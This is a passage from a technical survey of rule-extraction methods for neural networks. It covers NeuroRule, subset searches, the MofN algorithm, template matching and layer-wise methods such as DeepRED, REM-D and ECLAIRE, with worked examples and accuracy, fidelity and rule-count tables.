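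The remaining hidden units still had continuous activations. NeuroRule goes through the training records and assigns each activation to the nearest existing cluster if it lies within a set distance, here 0.6. Otherwise the activation starts a new cluster. NeuroRule then replaces each activation with its cluster's average and checks the network's accuracy again. If accuracy drops too much, it repeats the process with a smaller distance. In the example, the three units had three, two and three levels, which makes 18 combinations.

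One of these levels was 0.24, which is neither on nor off. When the other two units were at −1 and 0, the output for Group A was 0.93 with this unit at 0.24 and 0.11 with it at 1, so rounding 0.24 up to 1 would have reversed the decision. Clustering therefore relaxes the on-or-off assumption by letting a unit have several levels, as long as there are few enough to list.

Some hidden units keep too many inputs even after pruning. In *Extracting Rules from Neural Networks by Pruning and Hidden-Unit Splitting*, Setiono (1997) handles such a unit by training a small subnetwork to predict the unit's activation level, pruning the subnetwork in the same way, and repeating the process if necessary. Each subnetwork is a further approximation of the original network.

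NeuroRule extracted four rules for Group A, which are equivalent to the original definition on these data. The tree-based program C4.5rules produced 18 rules, and C4.5 reached 96.0% accuracy on the test set. The comparison favors NeuroRule because every boundary in the definition matches a boundary between NeuroRule's input ranges. C4.5 had to find the boundaries itself, and it placed the 100,000 boundary at 98,469.

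Three of the four rules also include commission, which isn't part of the definition. In the artificial data, people received a commission exactly when their salary was below 75,000, so "no commission" could replace "salary of at least 75,000". One rule assigns anyone under 40 with a salary below 100,000 and no commission to Group A. This contradicts the definition for a 30-year-old who earns 30,000 without commission, but the data contained no such person. When two inputs are this closely related, pruning may keep either one, so an input's presence in the rules doesn't show that it is the one that matters.

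Results were weaker on five other, harder definitions. After pruning, the networks had training accuracies between 90% and 92%, close to the limit, and C4.5 was more accurate on the test data for four of the five. Lu and colleagues note that a higher limit would preserve more accuracy but might produce more complex rules.

### Networks built to be read exactly

One can read a formula directly from the more recent networks in *Łukasiewicz Neural Networks Extended*, which use a logic where statements can be true to any degree from 0 to 1. Each unit adds up its weighted inputs and a bias, and cuts the result off at 0 and 1. With two inputs of weight 1, a bias of −1 gives max(0, x + y − 1), which is "x and y" in this logic, and a bias of 0 gives min(1, x + y), which is "x or y". A weight of −1 negates an input. The formula can represent graded activations because it is graded too. For two inputs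 of 0.48, both the unit and "or" give 0.96.

If every unit has weights of −1, 0 or 1 and a bias that matches "and" or "or", the formula gives the same output as the network on every input. Many units with whole-number weights have a bias that matches neither. For example, a unit with three inputs of weight 1 and a bias of −1 computes "at least 2 of 3" on true-or-false inputs. The extraction step then replaces such a unit with the closest combination of two-input units, and the formula is no longer exact.

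The paper's main theorem concerns deeper networks with skip connections, which add a layer's input to its output. The unit that joins the two always has two inputs of weight 1, so it computes "and" when its bias is −1 and "or" when its bias is 0. The units inside the layer still have to meet the conditions.

The paper tests three training methods on six standard data sets: mushrooms, heart disease, breast cancer and the three MONK problems, which are artificial tasks about robots with features such as body shape and jacket colour. One method, which combines a fast optimiser with skip connections, reached whole-number weights in all ten runs on MONK-3 but in none on breast cancer. The other two always reach whole-number weights, but their units usually need the approximation step. Only one formula in all the experiments needed no approximation. It came from a run on MONK-3 and was right on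 97.2% of test cases, while the average over the ten runs was 71.4%.

The paper does not compare these networks with ordinary ones, but Alexander and Mozer used the same MONK problems.

| Task | Ordinary network | Rules extracted from it | Łukasiewicz networks, best average |
|---|---|---|---|
| MONK-1 | 100% | 100% | 60.0% |
| MONK-2 | 100% | 100% | 70.4% |
| MONK-3 | 97.2% | 97.2% | 71.4% |

The loss of accuracy is very large. On MONK-2, a constant answer would score 67.1%. Even the exact formula may be incomplete. The paper attributes its remaining errors to noisy test labels, but Alexander and Mozer report that the noise is in the training set. The paper also reports 85.0% accuracy for a heart disease formula. This is hard to reconcile with its results table, where the same training method averages 60.0% with no variation between runs.

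### Whether it is still the same network

Rules from a pruned or specially trained network describe that network, which may not be the one in use. Craven adds that special training changes what a network tends to learn. If ordinary training suits a task better, extracting rules from a specially trained network avoids the problem of explaining the ordinary one. Suppose a bank's network is right on 98% of cases and its pruned copy on 90%. The two then disagree on between 8% and 12% of cases. Rules that match the copy perfectly disagree with the original just as often, so an auditor has to compare the rules with the original network.

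The usual reply is that the bank can replace the original network with the copy or with the rules themselves. Zhou calls this rule extraction using neural networks, as distinct from rule extraction for neural networks. I find this reply convincing only when the bank is free to replace its network and the replacement is more accurate than a readable model trained directly on the data. C4.5 did better than the pruned network on four of Lu and colleagues' eight tasks, so there would have been little reason to train a network for those tasks.

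## Searching for the rules of a single unit

If every input to a unit is either on or off, simple arithmetic on the unit's weights gives its rules. A set of conditions on the inputs makes a valid rule if the unit fires even when every other input has the value that lowers the weighted sum most. Towell and Shavlik call programs that look for such sets "subset" algorithms, because they search for subsets of a unit's connections whose weights are large enough to guarantee that the unit fires.

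### The worst case for the example unit

Craven's five-input unit has weights of 6, 4, 4, 0 and −4 and a bias of −9. With no conditions on the inputs, the sum is lowest when x1, x2 and x3 are false and x5 is true, at −9 − 4 = −13. Requiring x1 to be true raises this minimum by 6. Requiring x2 to be true, x3 to be true or x5 to be false raises it by 4 each. A condition on x4 has no effect. The sum has to exceed 0, so a set of conditions is valid when it raises the minimum by more than 13.

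One condition contributes at most 6 and two contribute at most 10, so every valid rule needs at least three. There are four ways to choose three conditions from the four that matter:

| Conditions | Total weight | Valid? |
|---|---|---|
| x1, x2, x3 | 14 | Yes |
| x1, x2, not x5 | 14 | Yes |
| x1, x3, not x5 | 14 | Yes |
| x2, x3, not x5 | 12 | No |

All four conditions together total 18, which is also enough, but the search discards the four-condition rule because it contains a shorter valid one. The three remaining rules are the unit's maximally general rules for y = 1.

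### Making the rule space smaller

This search left out "not x1" as a condition because requiring x1 to be false can only lower the sum, so it cannot help guarantee y = 1. In a single unit, the sign of each weight determines whether requiring that input to be true or requiring it to be false can help, so a rule either includes the input in that form or omits it. That leaves 2^n candidate rules instead of 3^n. The shortcut does not work for a whole network, where the same input can raise the output in some cases and lower it in others.

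Many searches also limit the number of conditions in a rule. If the limit is k, the number of candidates is the number of ways to choose at most k of the n inputs.

| Candidates | 5 inputs | 20 inputs |
|---|---|---|
| All conjunctive rules | 243 | 3,486,784,401 |
| With the signs of the weights known | 32 | 1,048,576 |
| With at most three conditions as well | 26 | 1,351 |

A program can also use the sizes of the weights to shorten the search. It first sorts the conditions from the largest weight to the smallest. If x1 fails on its own, the program can skip all other single conditions, since none of them contributes more. If x1 and x2 fail together, it can skip all other pairs. For the example unit, this leaves six sets to test instead of 14: one single condition, one pair and the four triples.

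Craven cites a result by Sethi and Yoo that, with this ordering, the number of sets to examine grows in proportion to

√(2/(πn)) · 2^n

For 20 inputs, the expression equals about 187,000, compared with about a million without the ordering. It still grows exponentially with the number of inputs. A better ordering would not change that, because a unit with 20 inputs can have as many as 184,756 maximally general rules, and a program that lists rules one at a time has to list them all.

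Branch-and-bound saves work by abandoning a group of candidates as soon as the program can tell that none of them will succeed. Suppose the program leaves out x1. The other three conditions total only 12, so it can drop every set without x1 at once, which removes half of the 16 possible sets. Neither branch-and-bound nor the ordering loses any rules, because both skip only sets that are certain to fail.

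Limiting the number of conditions in a rule loses some rules. If a unit fires when at least 11 of its 20 inputs are true, a search limited to 10 or fewer conditions finds no rules for it, however many cases the unit fires on. A limit that works for one task may therefore be useless for another. For one of their DNA tasks, Towell and Shavlik estimated from existing biological rules that even the lowest safe limit could require considering more than 100,000 sets. A low limit can also still produce many rules. Saito and Nakano, who searched for rules over a whole network's inputs, allowed at most four conditions and obtained more than 400 rules for one of 23 output units.

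### KT and SUBSET

Fu (1991), in *Rule Learning by Searching on Adapted Nets*, introduced one of the first unit-level searches, the KT algorithm. KT looks for confirming rules, which guarantee that a unit is on, and disconfirming rules, which guarantee that it is off. The same arithmetic in reverse gives the disconfirming rules for the example unit. The highest possible sum is 6 + 4 + 4 − 9 = 5, so the conditions have to lower it by at least 5. "Not x1" lowers it by 6 and is enough alone. "Not x2", "not x3" and "x5" lower it by 4 each, so any two are enough. The unit thus has four maximally general rules for y = 0, which cover the 24 inputs that the rules for y = 1 leave out.

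Having both kinds of rule is useful when a search is incomplete. With confirming rules alone, if no rule covers a case, the user can't tell whether the unit is off or the search missed a rule. With both kinds, the user knows that the search left that case undecided.

Fu tested KT successfully on networks that used infrared sensors to detect wind shear, a sudden change in wind that is dangerous to aircraft. Fu (1991), in *Translating neural networks into rule-based expert systems*, reports an analysis showing that the algorithm is tractable, while the survey *Demystifying Deep Neural Networks Through Interpretation* (2020) gives its running time as exponential. According to Craven, KT limits the number of conditions in a rule. Both accounts can be right, depending on whether that limit is fixed. If it stays at three, going from 20 inputs to 40 raises the number of candidates from 1,351 to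 10,701, which is manageable. If it has to rise with the number of inputs to find the rules, the number of candidates grows exponentially.

Towell and Shavlik wrote their own subset algorithm, SUBSET, for comparison with the method they were proposing. Instead of limiting the length of rules, it limits their number. It treats positive and negative weights separately. In the example unit, it first looks for sets of positive weights that total more than 9, enough to overcome the bias, and finds three:

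- x1 and x2, which exceed 9 by 1;
- x1 and x3, which also exceed it by 1;
- x1, x2 and x3, which exceed it by 5.

For each of these sets, SUBSET then looks for the smallest sets of negative weights that could cancel the excess. The weight of −4 on x5 cancels an excess of 1 but not an excess of 5, so the first two sets need the extra condition "not x5" and the third does not. This gives the same three rules as before. SUBSET has to keep the third set, even though it contains the first two, because only that set makes the unit fire when x5 is true.

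The user limits how many positive sets SUBSET may keep for each unit, and how many blocking sets it may keep for each positive set. The two limits cause different errors. If SUBSET stops after two positive sets, it misses the rule "x1 and x2 and x3". The rules it found are still valid, but they don't cover the cases where x1, x2, x3 and x5 are all true.

If the search finds too few blocking sets, the rules themselves are wrong. Suppose the unit had a sixth input with a weight of −4. Either x5 or x6 could then stop the unit from firing when only x1 and x2 support it. If SUBSET is limited to one blocking set, it could produce "if x1 and x2 and not x5, then y = 1", which is false when x6 is true and x3 is false. Anyone using rules from such a program therefore needs to know whether the search for blocking sets was complete.

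### One M-of-N rule in place of thousands

The weights also explain why the three rules for the example unit reduce to "x1, and at least 2 of (x2, x3, not x5)". When x1 is true, the worst-case sum is −7, and x2, x3 and "not x5" each add 4. One of them raises the sum to −3, and two raise it to 1. When x1 is false, all three raise the sum only to −1.

The saving here is small but grows quickly with the number of conditions. An "at least 11 of 20" rule replaces 167,960 conjunctive rules. No reader could recognise the pattern in such a list, even if a program had time to produce it. M-of-N rules suit units well because a unit with several equal weights counts how many of its conditions hold.

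*Layerwise Knowledge Extraction from Deep Convolutional Networks* (2020) returned to M-of-N rules for a similar reason. Many different input patterns can activate the same hidden unit, so a single conjunctive rule describes it poorly. A separate rule for every pattern would turn the network into a large lookup table.

### The MofN algorithm

Towell and Shavlik noticed M-of-N patterns in the output of SUBSET and designed an algorithm, MofN, that looks for them directly. It assumes that connections with similar weights are interchangeable, so that only the number of active connections in each group matters. It has six steps:

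1. Group the weights of each hidden and output unit. Each weight starts as its own group, and the algorithm keeps merging the two closest groups until no two are closer than 0.25.
2. Replace each weight with the average of its group.
3. Remove groups that don't affect whether the unit is on. The algorithm first removes those that cannot matter for any input, and then those that no training example needs.
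4. Retrain the biases, with the weights fixed and a steeper activation function, because the first three steps may have changed when the unit fires.
5. Write the unit as a rule that compares a weighted count of true conditions with a threshold.
6. Where possible, rewrite this rule without the weights, in M-of-N form.

Towell and Shavlik illustrate the steps with a unit that has seven inputs, A to G, and a threshold of 10.9. Three of its weights are close to 6 and four are close to 1. The first two steps set the three large weights, for A, C and F, to 6.1 and the four small ones to 1.1. Two large weights total 12.2, which exceeds the threshold, but one large weight and all four small ones total only 10.5. The small weights therefore never affect whether the total exceeds the threshold, and step 3 removes them. Step 5 gives "if 6.1 × the number true among A, C and F exceeds 10.9", which step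 6 shortens to "if at least 2 of (A, C, F)".

The last step can also produce several rules. In another of Towell and Shavlik's examples, a unit fires when

5.1 × (number true among B, C, D, E) + 3.5 × (number true among X, Y, Z) > 10

Three rules without weights are equivalent to the weighted rule: at least 2 of (B, C, D, E); at least 1 of (B, C, D, E) and at least 2 of (X, Y, Z); or all of X, Y and Z. If more than five rules would be needed, MofN keeps the weighted version, which is compact but harder to read.

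The computation MofN needs grows roughly with the cube of the number of connections per unit, while SUBSET's grows exponentially. However, MofN changes the unit before describing it, which can make its rules wrong. Suppose a unit has weights of 4.1, 4.0 and 3.9 and a threshold of 8.05. The only pair of weights that exceeds the threshold is the first two. After averaging, every pair totals 8.0, so retraining the bias can let all three pairs activate the unit or none of them, but not the first pair alone. Step 3 may also remove a group that is unnecessary for the training examples but matters for other inputs.

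### SUBSET and MofN on DNA

Towell and Shavlik (1993) compared the two algorithms on two tasks from molecular biology. The first was to recognise promoters in a set of 106 DNA sequences, half of them promoters. Each sequence had 57 positions, each holding one of four bases, so the networks had 228 inputs. The second task was to recognise splice junctions, the points where a cell cuts out superfluous stretches of genetic code. Each example was a sequence of 60 bases whose centre was the start of such a stretch, the end of one, or neither. The researchers used 1,000 of the 3,190 available examples because their computing power was limited.

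A program called KBANN set the networks' starting weights from existing biological rules rather than at random. It gave large weights to the connections that the rules called for and small weights to the rest, and training then adjusted all the weights. These networks suit MofN because their weights are grouped before training begins. Their hidden units also have names taken from the original rules, such as "minus35" for a region about 35 bases before the start of a gene. The extracted rules use these names, which assumes that training did not change what the units stood for.

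The original rules were poor classifiers. They recognised none of the promoters, so they were right on half of the examples in that task, and on 61% of the splice-junction examples.

Towell and Shavlik ran tenfold cross-validation ten times. In each run, they divided the examples into ten parts and tested on each part after training on the other nine. They also tested three programs that did not extract rules from networks: C4.5, which learns decision trees from the data alone; LINUS, which gives C4.5 the conclusions of the original rules as extra inputs; and EITHER, which edits the original rules directly.

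On promoters, the MofN rules were more accurate on test examples than the rules from SUBSET and all three other programs, with at least 99% confidence. Alexander and Mozer give the MofN rules' accuracy as 93% to 96%, and it did not differ significantly from that of the networks. On splice junctions, the MofN rules, the networks, C4.5 and LINUS did not differ significantly in accuracy, and SUBSET was much worse. EITHER could not handle the negated conditions in the original rules for this task. The case for extracting rules from a network is therefore much stronger for promoters than for splice junctions, where C4.5 did as well without a network.

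SUBSET also produced far more rules than MofN. It extracted 322 rules with 1,582 conditions for promoters, and 364 rules with 1,072 conditions for splice junctions. MofN extracted fewer rules than the original biological sets contained, but about as many conditions in total. In one published example, nine MofN rules described a promoter network with about 3,000 connections. However, the comparison counts MofN's rules before step 6, which can split one weighted rule into several.

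Towell and Shavlik call the nine rules "somewhat murky". Five of them still contain weights. One, for example, adds 4.0 for each match with one pattern of bases and 1.5 for each match with a second, and subtracts 1.5 for each match with a third. A biologist can still learn from the rules. The extracted rules accept a partial match with a pattern, whereas the original ones required every base to match. The network had also stopped using a group of rules about the twist of the DNA helix. EITHER dropped the same rules, so this probably reflects the data and not just the extraction method.

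The individual rules in a shortened SUBSET rule set for the same network were easier to read, but the set was wrong on about 25% of the training examples. The set's structure was also hard to see: three of its rules together amounted to "at least 2 of 3", and another 12 together approximated "at least 3 of 7".

The experiment also measured how often the rules matched the network's answers on the training examples, separately for the examples the network got right and those it got wrong.

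| Task | Method | Overall agreement | Agreement where the network is right | Agreement where the network is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Splice junctions | SUBSET | 86% | 0.87 | 0.38 |
| Splice junctions | MofN | 93% | 0.95 | 0.31 |
| Promoters | SUBSET | 87% | 0.90 | 0.24 |
| Promoters | MofN | 99% | 0.98 | 0.10 |

MofN has the higher overall agreement on both tasks but the lower agreement on the networks' mistakes. On promoters, its rules agree with the network on 99% of training examples, but the probability of agreement is only 0.10 where the network is wrong. Because there are only two possible answers, the rules are right in the other nine cases out of ten, so they do little to explain the network's errors. The 0.10 is uncertain because the networks made few mistakes on their training examples. The 99% is also slightly too high to be consistent with the rest of its row, since the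 overall rate must lie between the rates for examples the network gets right and examples it gets wrong.

Towell and Shavlik think that extraction removes some of the network's overfitting to the training examples. In an earlier version of the experiment, the promoter rules were more accurate than the networks on test examples. The advantage disappeared when the researchers changed the training procedure to reduce overfitting, because the networks improved while the rules stayed about as accurate as before. This supports their explanation and also means that the rules describe a somewhat simpler classifier than the network.

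Towell and Shavlik also tested the algorithms on two of the MONK problems, whose correct rules are known. MONK-2 asks whether exactly two of six features have their first value. Expressing this takes 15 conjunctive rules with six conditions each, or a single rule that requires at least 2 of the six but not at least 3. They damaged the correct rules, built networks from them, and trained each network on more and more examples until the network and the extracted rules classified all 432 possible cases correctly.

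In 12 of the 13 reported settings, MofN needed fewer examples than the network. It recovered the original MONK-1 rules exactly in four of five settings. SUBSET's results varied much more. In one MONK-1 setting it never found the correct rules, although the network reliably solved the problem after seeing half of the cases. Seven of the 15 ways of damaging the MONK-2 rules produced networks that could not learn even their training examples, and both algorithms rarely extracted correct rules from those networks.

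### MofN on ordinary networks

Towell and Shavlik limited MofN to networks built from rules, because the weights of an ordinary network need not form groups. Craven tried to remove this limit by adding a training penalty that pulls each unit's weights towards five values, which the network learns along with the weights. He tested the method on promoters and on predicting the stress in English words.

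| | Word stress | Promoters |
|---|---|---|
| Network accuracy | 87.0% | 92.1% |
| Accuracy of MofN rules | 83.0% | 88.9% |
| Accuracy of C4.5 rules | 79.9% | 86.5% |
| Number of MofN rules | 17.5 | 8.2 |
| Number of C4.5 rules | 233.5 | 23.2 |
| Conditions in MofN rules | 661.9 | 119.6 |
| Conditions in C4.5 rules | 466.5 | 47.3 |

On both tasks, the MofN rules were significantly more accurate than those C4.5 learned directly from the data. There were few MofN rules, but they were very long. Those for word stress averaged 38 conditions each, compared with two for C4.5 rules, so the number of rules alone is a poor measure of a rule set's readability.

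The penalty mattered less than expected. Without it, MofN did equally well on promoters and was practically as accurate on word stress (83.1%), although its word stress rules contained 108 more conditions. Towell had earlier reported that MofN did not find small, accurate rule sets in ordinary networks. Craven's results suggest that it can produce reasonably accurate rules without grouped weights, at least on these two tasks, and that grouping mainly makes the rules shorter.

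### Matching a unit to a template

Alexander and Mozer's method uses templates instead of grouping. A template is the pattern of p, −p and 0 that an ideal unit's weights would have for a given M-of-N rule, and the method chooses the template nearest to the unit's actual weights. With 20 inputs, there are over 46 billion M-of-N rules. Alexander and Mozer cite a proof that, if the inputs take the values −1 and 1 instead of 0 and 1, at most one template is necessary for each choice of M and N. The number of templates then grows only with the square of the number of inputs, and 20 inputs need 110.

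To build a template, the program keeps the N weights that are largest in absolute value, gives each the size p and its original sign, and sets the others to 0. The template's bias is cp, where c = 1 + N − 2M. The program considers only templates whose bias has the same sign as the unit's bias b. It then chooses the p that brings the template as close as possible to the unit:

p = (sum of the N largest absolute weights + c·b) / (N + c²)

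The nearest template does not always give the best rule, as the example unit shows. With inputs of −1 and 1, its weights become 3, 2, 2, 0 and −2, and its bias becomes −4. The table compares two simple M-of-N rules with the correct one. Distance is the sum of the squared differences between the template and the unit.

| Rule for y = 1 | Best p | Distance | Wrong on |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 4 of (x1, x2, x3, not x5) | 1.62 | 3.08 | 6 of 32 inputs |
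| At least 3 of (x1, x2, x3, not x5) | 2.60 | 3.20 | 2 of 32 inputs |
| x1, and at least 2 of (x2, x3, not x5) | 1.82 | 0.64 | None |

Among the simple rules, the method would choose the first, although the second makes a third as many errors. The distance measures how similar the weights are, and a small change in the weights can change the answer on many inputs or on none. The correct rule has a different form, combining an M-of-N rule with a condition that must always hold. One possible template for it, with weights of 2p, p, p, 0 and −p and a bias of −2p, is by far the closest of the three. Alexander and Mozer's extended search includes rules of this form and still needs only 1,250 templates for 20 inputs.

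Alexander and Mozer trained a network with a single unit to recognize promoters and extracted one rule, which requires at least 5 of 13 listed bases to be present. Averaged over repeated runs, the rules were right on 87.6% of test cases and the networks on 94.2%. The rules' accuracy was well below the 93% to 96% of Towell and Shavlik, whose rule set included five long weighted rules. Alexander and Mozer argue that such rules give too much numerical detail for a general description. On congressional voting and breast cancer, the extracted rules were within 0.6 percentage points of the networks, so the accuracy lost in extraction depends heavily on the task.

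### Exact rules without listing every subset

MofN and template matching are fast because they approximate. Liu, Melkman and Akutsu (2020), in *Extracting Boolean and Probabilistic Rules from Trained Neural Networks*, developed a method that is exact for a single threshold unit and still finds M-of-N patterns. It first removes negative weights by negating their inputs, and sorts the rest by size. The example unit then fires when

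6·x1 + 4·x2 + 4·x3 + 4·(not x5) > 13

The 13 is the same number as in the subset search. A quick test shows whether a unit of this form computes an M-of-N rule over all its inputs. It checks that the M smallest weights together are enough to fire the unit and the M − 1 largest are not, which means that any M conditions are enough and any fewer are not. A second quick test checks for rules that nest "and" and "or", such as "x1 and (x2 or x3)".

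If both tests fail, the method splits the problem on the input with the largest weight, which is x1 in the example. When x1 is true, the other three conditions must contribute more than 7 in total for the unit to fire. Any two contribute 8 and one contributes only 4, so the rule is "at least 2 of 3". When x1 is false, they must contribute more than 13, but all three contribute only 12, so the unit never fires. The method therefore finds the exact rule, "x1 and at least 2 of (x2, x3, not x5)", without searching through the subsets.

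This works well when the unit has a simple structure. Otherwise the splitting can continue until both the running time and the length of the rule are exponential. Even one irrelevant input can keep the method from finding a short rule. Liu and colleagues give the example of a unit with weights of 12, 11, 11, 10, 10, 10 and 1 that fires when the total is at least 29. It computes "at least 3 of the first six", since any three of those six weights total at least 30 and any two total at most 23. But the quick test adds up the three smallest weights, including the 1, and gets only 21, so the method returns a long nested formula instead. MofN's elimination step would remove the seventh input first, because a weight of 1 never changes whether this unit fires.

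## Combining unit rules into rules for the whole network

A unit-level search produces rules such as "if h1 and not h2, then malignant", where h1 and h2 are hidden units. A doctor can't apply this rule without knowing which measurements turn h1 and h2 on. Most unit-level extractors therefore replace each hidden unit with its own rules until only the network's inputs remain, a step called substitution.

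### How substitution works

Zilke, in *Extracting Rules from Deep Neural Networks*, illustrates substitution with CRED, an earlier method for networks with one hidden layer. CRED finds this rule for the output:

- if h2 > 0.5 and h1 ≤ 0.6, then class 1.

It then finds rules for each of the two conditions. The input i0 is a number, and i1 is a category (a, b or c). Three rules lead to h2 > 0.5:

- i0 > 0.5;
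- i0 ≤ 0.5 and i1 = a;
- i0 ≤ 0.5 and i1 = b.

Only one rule, i0 ≤ 0.4, leads to h1 ≤ 0.6. Combining it with each of the other three gives three candidate rules for class 1. The first would need i0 to be both above 0.5 and at most 0.4, so CRED deletes it. In the other two, "i0 ≤ 0.5" is redundant. Removing it leaves "if i0 ≤ 0.4 and i1 = a, then class 1" and the same rule with i1 = b.

If the output rule requires a hidden unit to be off, the extractor needs that unit's disconfirming rules, such as those that KT finds.

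### How quickly the rules multiply

Suppose an output unit fires when at least 2 of 3 hidden units are on, and each hidden unit has four rules. Each of the three pairs of hidden units gives 4 × 4 = 16 combinations, so substitution produces 48 rules before simplification. In general, a rule with k hidden conditions becomes r^k rules if each condition has r rules.

Depth makes this much worse. If every hidden unit has four rules with two conditions each, an output rule with two conditions becomes 16 rules after one substitution, 4,096 after two and about 268 million after three. Simplification can remove many of them, but a program that simplifies only after each substitution has to generate them first.

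Sometimes the rule set is huge even after perfect simplification. The parity function, which Zilke calls XOR, outputs 1 when an odd number of its inputs are true. With ten inputs, a valid conjunctive rule must include all ten, because changing any omitted input would change the output. Each rule therefore covers one combination of inputs. Of the 1,024 combinations, 512 have an odd number of true inputs, so any extractor that produces valid conjunctive rules needs 512 rules with ten conditions each.

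A small network can compute parity by working in pairs. Zilke built one by hand for eight inputs, with 20 hidden units. The network determines whether exactly one input in each pair is true, then does the same with pairs of results, and so on. Conjunctive rules over the inputs need 1,024 conditions to describe this network. If the rules may refer to the intermediate results, two short rules per pair are enough, for a total of 14 rules and 28 conditions. For ten inputs, 18 such rules would replace 512 rules over the inputs.

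### Keeping the hidden units

Leaving the hidden units in the rules also helps in the 2-of-3 example, where one M-of-N rule for the output and 12 rules for the hidden units replace the 48 rules. But the reader then has to know what each hidden unit stands for. Zilke gives the example of a unit that fires when h1 and h2 are both off. "Not h1 and not h2" means nothing to a reader who doesn't know that h1 stands for "both inputs are true" and h2 for "neither input is true". Given those meanings, the unit detects that exactly one input is true.

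Towell and Shavlik could take the names for hidden units from biological rules, but in an ordinary network someone has to work them out. Zilke suggests removing all the layers after a hidden unit, so that the unit becomes an output, and running an extractor on what is left. Removing early layers as well gives rules in terms of a chosen hidden layer. If the network has a distributed representation, this may still not produce a name for the unit.

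### How errors accumulate

Unit rules are often approximate. Suppose an output unit fires only when three hidden units are all on, and the rules for each hidden unit are right on 95% of cases. If the errors are independent, all three are right on only about 86% of cases. Some of these errors don't affect the output, which stays off if any of the three units is off. But in a deeper network, the second layer's rules take the first layer's errors as inputs and add more.

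Some of these errors arise because the rules have the wrong form. A single unit with weights of 1 and −1 can test whether i1 is at least as large as i2. A decision tree has to approximate this slanted boundary with steps. Zilke notes that in the worst case it may need a split for every training example.

### DeepRED and REM-D

Zilke's DeepRED extends CRED to networks with several hidden layers. It first runs the training examples through the network and records every activation. For each class, it uses C4.5 to grow a decision tree that predicts the network's answer from the activations in the last hidden layer. For each condition in this tree, such as h2 > 0.5, it grows a new tree that predicts from the previous layer whether the condition holds. DeepRED repeats this step back to the inputs, ignoring any hidden unit that no tree uses. Finally, it merges the rules layer by layer, starting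 at the output, and removes contradictions and redundant conditions after each merge.

Zilke tested DeepRED on five networks, limiting each run to 10,000 MB of memory and 24 hours. Of the 141 runs, 65 failed, including 54 that ran out of memory while DeepRED was merging rules. One run on a network that distinguished handwritten zeros from other digits produced 275,104 rules, and Zilke's program could not finish measuring their fidelity in the time allowed.

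The surrogate used for comparison was C4.5 trained directly on the network's outputs. For the digit network, one DeepRED rule set contained 120,426 conditions and had a fidelity of about 94%. The surrogate reached about the same fidelity with eight conditions.

DeepRED did much better on eight-input parity. From 150 of the 256 possible inputs, it extracted rules that matched the network on every test case, while the surrogate never did better than guessing. DeepRED could use the network's division of the problem into pairs of inputs. To learn how the network handles one pair, it needs only examples of that pair's four possible combinations of values, whatever the other inputs are.

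DeepRED had mixed results on two artificial tasks. On one, four DeepRED rules with 12 conditions had a fidelity of about 93%, while a comparable surrogate needed 35 rules with 265 conditions. But DeepRED's rules left out one of the three rules that defined the task, the one that compared real-valued inputs with one another. On the other task, which suited decision trees, the surrogate did better.

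In *REM*, Shams, Dimanov and colleagues developed a faster version called REM-D. It uses C5.0, the successor to C4.5, and saves memory by substituting rules as soon as it has extracted them. The researchers applied REM-D to networks that predicted two classifications of breast tumours from the activity of about 1,000 genes.

| Task | Fidelity | Median number of rules | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
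| Tissue type (ductal or lobular) | 88.4% | 137 | Under 3 minutes |
| Oestrogen-receptor status | 92.6% | 103 | Under 2 minutes |

In the first result, the extracted rules were right on 88.6% of cases. Always predicting the most common tumour type would have been more accurate, since about 91% of the patients in that task had it.

### ECLAIRE

Espinosa Zarlenga, Shams and Jamnik (2021), in *Efficient Decompositional Rule Extraction for Deep Neural Networks*, avoid multiplying rules by substituting a whole if-part at once. Their method, ECLAIRE, works in two steps:

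1. For each hidden layer, it trains a tree to predict the network's final answer from that layer's activations, and turns the tree into rules.
2. For each of these rules, it trains another tree to predict from the network's inputs whether the entire if-part holds. The paths that lead to "true" become rules for the same class.

ECLAIRE pools the rules from all layers and combines their predictions by voting. If two intermediate rules turn into N1 and N2 input rules, the total is N1 + N2. DeepRED and REM-D replace each condition separately, so a single rule whose two conditions have N1 and N2 rules can turn into N1 × N2 rules. ECLAIRE also needs only two approximations however deep the network is, so errors don't pass through a chain of layers. Its running time grows in proportion to the number of layers but with the cube of the number of training examples. However, its final rules don't show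 how one layer depends on the layer before.

Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues compared the methods on a 2016 laptop, using a version of DeepRED that uses C5.0. The surrogate in the tables is C5.0 trained on the network's outputs.

| Task | Surrogate fidelity | DeepRED fidelity | REM-D fidelity | ECLAIRE fidelity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| XOR | 53.0% | 88.1% | 88.2% | 91.4% |
| Receptor status | 93.0% | 92.3% | 92.3% | 94.7% |
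| Tissue type | 89.3% | 89.3% | 89.4% | 89.4% |
| Gamma rays (MAGIC) | 85.4% | 81.0% | 81.1% | 87.4% |
| Neutrinos (MiniBooNE) | 94.1% | 86.4% | 87.3% | 94.6% |
| Letters | 60.3% | 4.1% | 4.0% | 55.7% |

The next table gives the average number of rules, with the extraction time in seconds in brackets.

| Task | Surrogate | DeepRED | REM-D | ECLAIRE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| XOR | 1 (0.2) | 9,150 (391) | 3,337 (116) | 87 (4) |
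| Receptor status | 22 (21) | 4,141 (329) | 1,573 (155) | 48 (61) |
| Tissue type | 13 (17) | 599 (523) | 71 (129) | 30 (54) |
| Gamma rays | 58 (3) | 5,143 (708) | 3,617 (356) | 396 (58) |
| Neutrinos | 151 (87) | 263 (3,983) | 1,183 (2,981) | 1,485 (2,931) |
| Letters | 468 (5) | 16,203 (2,849) | 13,144 (1,577) | 1,219 (473) |

ECLAIRE is clearly better than DeepRED and REM-D, but its advantage over the surrogate is small. On four of the six tasks, the fidelities of ECLAIRE and the surrogate are within about two percentage points of each other, and on letters the surrogate has higher fidelity. The surrogate is also faster and produces fewer rules on every task. All the fidelity figures are probably somewhat too high, because the researchers tried several settings for each method and reported the one that did best on the test data.

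The choice of tree learner can matter more than access to the hidden layers. Replacing C5.0 with CART, another standard tree learner, raised fidelity on letters to 85.2% for the surrogate and 85.3% for ECLAIRE. A version of ECLAIRE that also used the raw inputs as a layer reached 88.8%, with about 4,800 rules.

The XOR task here has ten real-valued inputs, and the answer depends only on whether exactly one of the first two is above 0.5. Four rules with two conditions each would describe this completely. ECLAIRE extracted 87, although the network had not learned the function perfectly (it was 96.6% accurate).

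The number of rules from DeepRED and REM-D also varied widely between training runs. For REM-D on XOR, the standard deviation was 6,281, nearly twice the average. Shams and colleagues had suspected that some training runs produce hidden layers that are harder to interpret. Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues attribute the variation to substitution, because small changes in the data can change a tree a lot, and DeepRED and REM-D multiply the effects. The second explanation seems more likely, since ECLAIRE's standard deviation on the same task was 16.

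### Later comparisons

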